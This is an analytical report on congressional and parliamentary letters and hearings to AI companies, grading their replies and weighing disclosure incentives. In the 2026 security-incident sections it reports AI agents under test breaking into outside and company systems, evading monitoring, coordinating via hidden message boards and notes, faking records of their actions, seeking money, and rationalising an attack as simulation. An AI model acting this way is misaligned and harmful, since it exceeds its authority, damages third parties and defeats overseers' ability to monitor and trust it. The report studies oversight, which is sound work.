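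On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking its word. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, asked Google to treat any model that the public can use as deployed, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say for each model which government agencies and outside groups had tested it and when. The signatories came from several parties and sat in Westminster and the devolved parliaments, but no committee backed them. PauseAI's volunteers had recruited them by email.

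Google answered through the press. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Google had earlier declined to say whether AISI had tested the model. But *TIME* reported on the same day that Google had not given AISI access before the release. Both statements can be true, because AISI could have tested the model afterwards, but someone who saw only Google's statement would probably have assumed that the checks came before the release.

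The statement partly met the third request and did not address the first two. Still, after a letter from lawmakers without formal powers, Google disclosed two checkable facts about a specific model, which is more than Schatz's twelve questions produced. Reporters probably deserve much of the credit. They had been asking Google about the institute since April, and the letter gave them a reason to ask again and gave Google a reason to answer.

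The letter cannot have caused the longer safety report, which Google had published two months earlier. An MP had also asked the government in July whether Google had kept its Seoul promises. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

### Why silence does not look worse

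Economic theory suggests that companies should disclose much more than this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the argument in 1981. Suppose that every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common. Each company knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all stayed silent, lawmakers would assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the companies with the very lowest scores stayed silent, and lawmakers could safely treat silence as an admission of a low score.

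The argument fails if lawmakers cannot tell whether a company knows its score. Suppose 30 of 120 companies have never measured their safety. In equilibrium, those 30 stay silent, and so do the 30 measured companies that score below 33. The unmeasured companies average 50 and the ones hiding a bad score average about 17, so lawmakers will estimate a silent company's score at 33, and no company that scores lower wants to correct them.

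In question 10 of the Schatz letter, the senators asked how large a risk had to be before OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch it. OpenAI did not say. It may have known and preferred not to share the answer, or it may never have worked it out. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by asking companies to write "we have not measured this" where that is true. That answer would be informative, and a company that had measured the risk would have to lie to give it.

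Disclosure also costs something, and a company's reputation with lawmakers may not be worth the price. Let *c* be the cost of publishing a score, in the same points, and let *w* be the value to the company of being thought one point safer. Publishing a score *x* is worth *wx − c*. If every company below some cut-off *t* stays silent, lawmakers assume that a silent company scores *t*/2, so silence is worth *wt*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between the two, which gives:

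*t = 2c / w*

With *c* at 10 and *w* at 1, only companies scoring below 20 stay silent. If lawmakers' opinion matters half as much (*w* = 0.5), the cut-off rises to 40. If it matters a fifth as much (*w* = 0.2), the cut-off reaches 100 and no company gains by publishing, however safe it is. When the consequences are weak, safe companies stay silent as well as unsafe ones, which may be why OpenAI did not bother to rule out something it probably never intended to do.

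The consequences of silence have been mild. When four companies did not reply to Warner, he named them in the last line of a press release. A company that replies courteously but skips two questions may avoid even that, since someone has to compare the reply with the questions to notice. Lawmakers sometimes do. Casar told OpenAI that its answer to his August 2026 letter was "silent" on whether it would commit to certain guardrails, and he set a new deadline. But as a member of the minority, he could do little more than write again.

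The theory also depends on companies being unable to lie, which the false-statements law only partly ensures. That law does not punish omissions, so a lawyer protecting a client will prefer a vague sentence to a precise one that might prove wrong.

### When secrecy is justified

Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding some of what lawmakers ask for, and the strongest is security. A full answer to Schatz's fifth question, on protecting models from theft, would help thieves if it became public. That justifies keeping the design of the defences secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of serious breaches in the past year or whether an outside firm has tested the defences. A company could also describe the defences to senators in a private briefing.

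Most of Warren's questions involve trade secrets. Rivals and suppliers would like to see OpenAI's revenue forecasts and contract terms, and there is no firm guarantee that a letter to one senator will stay confidential. The case for withholding answers is weaker for her questions about talks with the government, because the public has an interest in knowing who asked for loan guarantees.

Privacy protects the people in a company's records more than it protects the company. OpenAI should not send senators a teenager's conversations or the name of an employee who complained. It could instead give the number of conversations or complaints, although managers or colleagues might still guess who complained if there were only one or two complaints.

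Litigation may be the main reason the companies' replies are worded as they are. When Cassidy and Hawley wrote, families were already suing chatbot companies over suicides, and a plaintiff's lawyer would study any written account of what a company tracked and when. When Schatz asked about OpenAI's former exit agreements, they were the subject of a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company in that position tends to repeat sentences its lawyers have already approved, which are usually ones it has published.

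These reasons apply to much of what Warren and Schatz asked for, but to little of what Warner found missing. A company could say how many people enforce its rules on election deepfakes, or how victims of impersonation can report a deepfake, without giving much help to attackers, rivals or plaintiffs. When a company is vague about such harmless details, lawmakers have better grounds for suspecting that it has little to describe.

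## What did lawmakers learn from OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 security incidents?

Lawmakers learned a great deal about the 2026 security incidents, but hardly any of it came from the companies' replies to their letters. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, House Democrats sent the two companies 40 numbered questions. Judging by lawmakers' and reporters' accounts of the replies, only one answer contained a clearly new fact. Most of the other information came from the companies' public reports, an outside review, journalists and independent researchers.

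### The letters and the replies

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, announced on 16 July that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible and promised a technical report "in the coming weeks" (OpenAI, 2026). In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it announced three incidents, the earliest from April.

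On 31 July, in the first letter from Congress, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. The letter, which House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) published, contained no numbered questions and no deadline. A briefing can bring out details that a company would never put in writing, but it leaves the public with nothing to check. Sam Altman was also due to meet Senator Mark Warner that week, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026).

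On 10 August, Greg Casar asked for much more. He and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), and he and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic 17. Many of the questions had several parts. The lawmakers set a deadline of 24 August and asked both companies to publish their logs, the detailed records of what the models had done.

These questions were more exacting than the ones senators asked OpenAI in 2024, because a company cannot answer them by describing its procedures. Both letters asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had exceeded its authority, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

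Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate review of the incident. OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week late. On 2 September Casar called both replies "insufficient" and gave the companies until 15 September to answer in full.

Three senators wrote to OpenAI the following week. Blumenthal (2026) sent seven questions on 9 September, with answers due by 24 September. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with 16 questions and a request for documents by 1 October, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from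 both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley's letter probably carried the most legal weight, because he announced a formal investigation as a subcommittee chair and the false-statements law would therefore probably apply to OpenAI's answers.

### Grading OpenAI's reply

The grades below follow the scheme used for OpenAI's 2024 reply to Senator Schatz. They rest mainly on Casar's follow-up letters, which quote and summarise the replies. Because Casar had a reason to dwell on the gaps, the grading favours the companies. If a company's published account answered any part of a question, its reply gets credit for that part as "already public". This seems fair to OpenAI because, as Casar noted, its reply referred him to its published reports, a conference talk and the outside review.

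| Question to OpenAI, abridged | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When did each stage of the attack happen, and what data did the models take? | Published a dated timeline, but did not say where the data ended up | Already public |
| 2. Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model | Already public |
| 3. Does OpenAI use the same models internally for other purposes? | A few staff used the research model for research | Already public |
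| 4. How often have such models reached the internet without permission? | Acknowledged earlier cases in May and June, but gave no number | No answer |
| 5. When could OpenAI have stopped the attack? | Admitted that early signals could have led to a faster response | Already public |
| 7. How will it prevent a repeat, and will it guarantee that? | Listed new safeguards, but gave no guarantee | Already public |
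| 8. How did it monitor the models, and did monitoring fail in earlier tests? | Described its alerts, but not the earlier failures | Already public |
| 10. When did it learn that models could escape their test environments? | A team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May | Already public |
| 11. How had it classified the models under its safety framework? | Nothing | No answer |
| 12. What were the agents trying to do, and what were their instructions? | Described both, but did not release the instructions | Already public |
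| 13. How often in the past year did models in internal use exceed their authority? | Nothing | No answer |
| 14. Did the models have the usual safety training and safeguards? | They ran with reduced safeguards | Already public |
| 15. Did any model try to undermine OpenAI's control of later ones? | Described messages and code that some agents left and others used | Already public |
| 16. How many unknown software flaws did the models find? | Described several and said it had told the software's maker | Already public |
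| 17. Which other accounts did models access? | Described some, without naming every service | Already public |
| 18. Were there similar incidents, and has OpenAI found them all? | Described earlier misuse of Hugging Face accounts, but did not claim a full count | Already public |
| 19. Which training did it pause? | That of the research model and models derived from it | Already public |
| 20. Is its next model related to the ones involved? | A relative of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, took part in a later attack on OpenAI's own systems | Already public |
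| 21. What are its rules for reporting incidents, and whom did it tell? | Described its alert process, but named no government agency | Already public |
| 6, 9, 22, 23. Earlier warnings, knowledge of the models' abilities, compliance with its safety framework, remaining uncertainties | Unclear | Not graded |

None of the 19 graded questions had a clearly new answer. Sixteen had answers that were already public, and three had no answer. A stricter grader would give OpenAI lower marks, because Casar identified missing parts in six of the 16 answers.

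News coverage made OpenAI's reply look more informative than it was. Reporters who had seen it led with the company's work on "automated shutdown capabilities" (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026), and also mentioned closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access during tests. But The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in its technical report. For now, alerts still go to staff, who decide whether to pause the activity and do so if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

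### Grading Anthropic's reply

| Question to Anthropic, abridged | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When did each incident happen, and how did Anthropic find out? | It found them in a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | Already public |
| 4. Had anyone warned Anthropic of the risk? | Nothing | No answer |
| 7. How will it prevent a repeat, and will it guarantee that? | Said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents | General assurance |
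| 9. What were the models trying to do, and how did they reason? | Described some of the reasoning, but did not release the instructions | Already public |
| 10. How often in the past year did models in internal use exceed their authority? | Nothing | No answer |
| 11. Did the models have the usual safety training and safeguards? | They ran without the usual safeguards | Already public |
| 12. How many unknown software flaws did the models find? | The incidents did not depend on any | Already public |
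| 13. Were there other incidents, and has Anthropic found them all? | Reported three, without explaining what its review covered | Already public |
| 15. How did a model try to get money, and how close did it come? | Had already said that the attempts failed; gave incomplete details | Already public |
| 16. Did Anthropic test its explanation by any means except reading transcripts? | It had run further experiments, but said little about the results | New fact |
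| 14, 17. Rules for reporting incidents, remaining uncertainties | Incomplete, in Casar's view | Not graded |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 8. Other uses of the models, chances to stop them, checks on the testing partner, the partner's failure to notice, monitoring | Unclear | Not graded |

Casar's most technical question produced the new fact. Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to a faulty test set-up, arguing that the models wrongly believed they were in a simulation. Its evidence was the reasoning the models had written down. In the letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), Casar pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. He asked whether Anthropic had checked the explanation in other ways, such as by rerunning the models under changed conditions.

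Anthropic told lawmakers that it had run follow-up experiments, including some to test what the models believed, but did not tell them the results. The results mattered because the models' beliefs were the central question, and Anthropic's account of one model, Mythos 5, was ambiguous. The model had recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

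Casar was a little unfair to say in his follow-up that he was repeating question 4 when he asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The original question had asked only whether anyone had warned Anthropic that it was at risk of such an incident. The new version was better because it also asked whether the company had kept network records and who was supposed to read them, which a company can hardly answer without giving a checkable fact.

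### What stayed unanswered

Casar's follow-up letters identified these gaps, among others:

- Neither company said how often models in internal use had exceeded their authority in the past year, or how many of those cases it had disclosed.
- Neither said whether it would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before it had safeguards to prevent a repeat.
- OpenAI did not say what risk level it had assigned to the models, or whether the required safeguards were in place when the test began.
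- OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a Reuters report that earlier tests had produced cases of disconnected monitoring.
- OpenAI did not explain what became of the passwords and data that its models took.
- Anthropic did not say which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

The first gap is the most serious. Lawmakers cannot tell from one public incident whether a company's models overstepped once, or overstepped 50 times and harmed no outsider on 49 of those occasions. The two cases would need very different remedies. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

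The risk classification would have let lawmakers check whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Casar's August letter said that in February OpenAI had rated a model high-risk for cybersecurity but released it without certain safeguards the framework prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act on its own for long periods. In July its agents acted on their own for days, so it matters whether the company had changed its assessment before the test.

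Anthropic first counted three incidents, but its review had missed a set of test transcripts. The company later disclosed that it found the missing set in August, while collecting records to share with METR, and then discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026. Casar had asked on 10 August whether the company had found everything. Preparing the records for an outside reviewer gave Anthropic a practical reason to look again, which a question in a letter may not do.

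### Where the facts came from

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct are in its own technical report. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack until 20 July.

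The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley relied on this account when he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". His investigation therefore began with what OpenAI had already admitted.

The outside reviewers found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the records of their own actions. Casar used several of these findings in his follow-up letter, which was much better informed than his first.

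Journalists supplied facts that neither the company nor the reviewers had given. Casar drew on Reuters for his questions about disconnected monitoring and about notes that an agent had reportedly left for others. Blumenthal took his account of the restrictions on the outside review from the *New York Times*.

According to Blumenthal's letter, independent researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI's public account of the incident had not mentioned the posts. The researchers also suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off its agents' access. If that is right, OpenAI left out a relevant episode when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Blumenthal asked when the company had found out about the activity and why it had not disclosed it.

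Lawmakers were the first to learn of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, and perhaps of the exact date its review began, but these facts were minor by comparison. The letters were more useful for collecting what others had found and showing what was still missing.

### What the outside reviewers could not see

The review was the best source for what the agents did, but OpenAI decided its scope. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The questions covered the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had collaborated or hidden what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed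 to what the agents did.

They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the company's investigation and planned remedies were adequate, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Lawmakers most needed independent answers to these questions because OpenAI was judging its own performance on each one.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the May message boards and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Blumenthal complained that the reviewers had seen only one week, which is roughly right about the data, though the agreed period was longer.

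The reviewers also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running the model, conducting interviews and searching training data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version. The reviewers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

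The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word), so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught mistakes in the agents' work and said they could not rule out deliberate deception.

The reviewers also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR needs companies to keep inviting it in, and the reviewers knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from doing so. They said this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

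The review still had some value. OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice after they had raised questions about the data, and the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Lawmakers had no comparable access. But access by invitation cannot replace an inquiry that the company has no power to limit. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley criticised OpenAI for giving the reviewers too little access.

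### OpenAI's defence

In response to the senators, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report." This is a fairly strong defence of how the company accounted for the attack on Hugging Face. The report gives dates for the chances OpenAI's own staff missed, and because anyone can read it, it is more useful than a private letter to one member of Congress.

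It is a weaker defence on other subjects. Most of Casar's remaining questions were about OpenAI's record over the past year and its compliance with its own policies, and a detailed account of one incident cannot answer them. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from the report. The outside reviewers' assurance about redactions covers only their own document, so it does not answer his complaint.

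OpenAI had better grounds for refusing to publish the logs, which could contain working attack methods and other companies' passwords and data. Lawmakers might also have learned less from publication than they hoped. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them. A more practical request would be to let a technical team chosen by Congress search the logs in private and report on questions Congress had set.

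### Did the letters change anything?

OpenAI had promised its technical report in July and agreed the terms of the outside review on 29 July, 12 days before Casar sent his letter. The reviewers made their last visit on 15 and 16 August, so late August was a natural time to publish. The report came out two days after Casar's deadline. The deadline may have hurried OpenAI along or persuaded it to include more, but no document or insider's account shows that it did.

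The report's content also gives little sign of Casar's influence. OpenAI did not supply the logs, the models' risk classification or a count of how often models had exceeded their authority, which were his most distinctive requests.

OpenAI took its most expensive steps before the first of these letters, which came on 31 July. It stopped the tests on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and ended the model's training on 25 July. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day after Casar's follow-up. Blumenthal objected that the company itself had described the new model as "less monitorable".

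OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later, on 23 July, and Anthropic announced the results before Casar wrote. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had also paused and strengthened its tests by 31 August. In the same post, Anthropic supported a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. This bears on Casar's question about self-improving AI, but it did not commit Anthropic to slow down alone.

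Both companies were under other political pressure in these weeks. On 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation. House members had also proposed two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, one to let the government halt AI models and one to require independent security audits, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. A company that feared either bill had reason to publish a full report even if Casar had not written.

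Writing to both companies at once gave Casar a useful comparison. In his follow-up to Anthropic, he pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report and held back its largest planned training run, and he asked Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic later published an assessment of its four incidents, but it had already promised to investigate further and work with METR, so Casar deserves little of the credit.

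### The autumn deadlines

It is unclear whether the companies met Casar's 15 September deadline, or whether OpenAI met Blumenthal's 24 September deadline and Hawley's 1 October deadline. Casar had published the August replies, so anyone could compare them with his questions. The public can check any later answers in the same way only if the lawmakers or the companies publish them.

In August, House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker for a hearing, but it was Hawley's Senate subcommittee that held one on attacks by AI agents, on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

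The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. It asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents. No member of Congress had compelled the company to do so by letter.

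Hawley could also seek a subpoena. Democratic support would help him get one, and it may be easier to win than usual because Democrats in both chambers had spent two months asking OpenAI much the same questions.

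## Have hearings changed how AI companies behave?

Hearings have probably influenced when AI companies announced some changes, and occasionally what they changed. But the companies were usually also under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and journalists to do the same things. The strongest case is the safety of teenagers who use chatbots, where three companies tightened their rules within eleven weeks in 2025. Hearings on catastrophic risks have had no comparable effect.

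### What committees learn from witnesses

A committee's choice of witnesses affects what it can learn at a hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, compiles records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. About 25% of the witnesses were officials from government agencies, and about 9% represented corporations.

They used transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 to measure how much "analytical" information each witness gave, meaning claims about a policy that someone could in principle disprove, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. They counted words that tend to go with such claims, drawn partly from a standard dictionary's list of words about thinking and partly from the language members of Congress use when seeking information. A witness's score is the share of their words at the hearing that were on this combined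 list.

Agency officials and researchers from universities and think tanks scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 0.017, or roughly 32 more analytical words over the average testimony of about 1,923 words. The difference is modest, and the measure is crude because a witness can use many analytical words while saying something false, irrelevant or already public.

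Ban and her co-authors argue that committees look for more analytical witnesses under three conditions:

- The chair has not yet taken a position. When a hearing had no bill attached, committees invited more researchers and agency officials. When it had one, they turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, who could tell them how the bill would go down.
- One party controls both Congress and the presidency. Committees then invited more agency officials. Under divided government they distrusted the other party's officials and relied more on think tanks and universities.
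- Party leaders leave committees with enough expertise of their own. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on emerging technology. Committees that had depended most on internal advice then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses.

The third group of committees did not call more outside experts to replace the advice they had lost. It seems a committee needs some expertise to know which experts to call. A committee without it is at a disadvantage when questioning a frontier developer, whose staff know far more about its models than anyone in Congress.

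### Chatbots and teenagers, August to October 2025

| Date in 2025 | Pressure on the companies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have "romantic" or "sensual" conversations with children | Meta has already withdrawn those passages |
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into Meta | |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | |
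| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI lists safeguards that it hopes to improve |
| Late August | | Meta tells its chatbots to avoid self-harm, eating disorders and sexual subjects with teenagers |
| 2 September | | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to answer questions about chatbots and minors | |
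| 16 September | Hawley's subcommittee hears from three parents; another family sues Character.AI | Hours earlier, OpenAI announces separate rules for under-18s and a system to estimate users' ages |
| 18 September | Hawley demands documents from OpenAI and four other companies | |
| 29 September | | OpenAI introduces the parental controls |
| 28 October | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
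| 29 October | | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

Journalists deserve the credit for Meta's first change. In the letter that opened his inquiry, Hawley (2025) complained that Meta had retracted the rules only once they came to light. Senator Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023, but that letter seems to have achieved little. In a later letter, Markey's office noted that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public.

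Meta made its second change after Hawley opened his inquiry, so the inquiry may have contributed to it. But *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a post by the auditing firm BABL AI, reports that the change also followed criticism from both parties and the attorneys general's letter. Attorneys general can sue, so their letter is at least as plausible a cause as the inquiry.

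### What the parents' hearing revealed

No company sent a witness to the hearing on 16 September. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Hawley had invited executives from Meta and other companies, but they declined. The three parents, a child-safety advocate and a psychologist testified under oath.

Private citizens score lowest on Ban and colleagues' measure, but these parents had facts that no expert could have supplied. One mother, who had sued Character.AI anonymously and was speaking in public for the first time, testified that the company had forced her case into private arbitration by citing a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with the company's chatbots, said she had not been allowed to see his last messages, which the company had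 claimed were trade secrets.

This was useful evidence about how a company treats families after a disaster, but it could not show what the companies knew beforehand, how they had tested their products or how many other children were at risk. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI, Google and Snap for evidence on those questions by 17 October, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The letter was stern, but it was not a subpoena. BABL AI reports that Meta handed over some material in response to Hawley's earlier request, and that senators considered it incomplete.

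### How much credit does the hearing deserve?

OpenAI announced parental controls two weeks before the hearing and a week after the Raines sued, as Yu reported in *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit* (2025), so the hearing did not cause OpenAI to develop them. The lawsuit may not have started the work either, because the features had been in development since earlier in the year, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT protections after Florida teen’s suicide*.

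OpenAI's announcement on the morning of the hearing is a better candidate for a change that a hearing prompted. THE Journal's *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls* (2025) lists the company's promises. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing, and OpenAI might contact parents, or the authorities if harm was imminent. OpenAI published this a few hours before Adam Raine's father testified, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Instagram had also introduced its break reminders just before a hearing. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) adds that the company had spent the previous two weeks expanding its talks with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers.

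The hearing therefore probably determined when OpenAI announced its promises, and it may have sped up the work. Three weeks earlier, the Raines' lawsuit had asked a court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, offer parental controls and end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's promises resemble that list and match no request that came only from Congress, so it is hard to tell whether the senators influenced their content.

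Congress's influence is difficult to separate from that of lawsuits and regulators. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million and would save it an expected $40 million in lawsuits, $20 million in regulatory penalties and $10 million by making a new law less likely. The company will adopt the safeguard with or without pressure from Congress, because the first two savings total $60 million. If the safeguard costs $65 million, the company will adopt it only because of the extra $10 million saved by making a new law less likely. An outsider who sees only the sequence of events cannot tell which case occurred.

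Character.AI made the most drastic change. From 25 November it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which had been the product's main use. The bill introduced the day before the announcement would have required something very similar, so there is more reason to suspect Congress's influence here than at OpenAI. But the company could hardly have made such a decision in a day, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. Several families were also suing it. By its own account, minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up less than the ban might suggest.

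### Did the changes protect teenagers?

The early tests were discouraging. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, bypassed ChatGPT's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he tested the system for alerting parents to a crisis, the alert took about a day to arrive. In November the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford University laboratory reported that ChatGPT and three other leading chatbots often missed signs of mental illness in teenagers. The chatbots usually responded well to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges, but did worse in long conversations like those Adam Raine had with ChatGPT.

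OpenAI began estimating users' ages more widely in January 2026, which should help with the problem of new accounts. None of these changes shows whether fewer teenagers have come to harm. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of how many weekly users show signs of suicidal planning covered all ages. To check whether the safeguards worked, a senator could ask for the same figure for teenagers alone, before and after each change.

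OpenAI also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2026, eight months after the hearing. The endorsement may have been a response to the parents and senators, but OpenAI gave up fairly little by making it, because lawmakers had written the bill mainly for social media and the Senate had already passed an earlier version by a wide margin. It would be stronger evidence of a change in behaviour if OpenAI used its lobbyists to help the bill through the House.

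### Sam Altman's call for licensing

OpenAI's earlier support for a law did not last. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke safety standards. He also supported independent audits. The one specific fact he gave about OpenAI's plans was that it was not training GPT-5 and did not intend to start within six months.

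Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published an outline for a licensing system that September, but Congress did not enact it. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In March 2025 it asked for federal protection from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the government. On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

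OpenAI can fairly say that opposing a state bill is consistent with wanting a federal one. Altman's May 2025 statement is much harder to reconcile with his 2023 proposal, since a licence is a form of government approval. He may have sincerely changed his mind as Chinese competitors caught up. A witness who says under oath what he thinks the law should be has not promised anything, so he commits no crime by lobbying for the opposite two years later.

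The senators were unusually friendly to Altman in 2023, and he agreed with them that AI needed regulating. No bill was close to passing, so his agreement committed OpenAI to very little and is poor evidence that the hearing changed the company's conduct.

### Anthropic on AI-run espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had carried out most of the work. The House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who led the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, appeared in his place before two of the committee's subcommittees on 17 December.

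Graham was arguably the better witness, because he knew the technical details. But his account of the attack largely followed the report that Anthropic had published a month earlier, after closing the hackers' accounts. Much of what he added was advice to the government, such as to test models for abilities that threaten national security and to share more intelligence about attacks. The hearing helped legislators understand a new danger, but they learned little that they couldn't have learned by reading the report carefully, and there is no sign that the hearing changed Anthropic's conduct.

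Nobody at either hearing had lost a child, and no lawsuit sought the same safeguards. The harms discussed were mostly in the future, or in Anthropic's case had affected organisations it did not name. A developer in that position can cooperate fully with a committee without giving anything up.

### Eleven hours with Nvidia's chief executive

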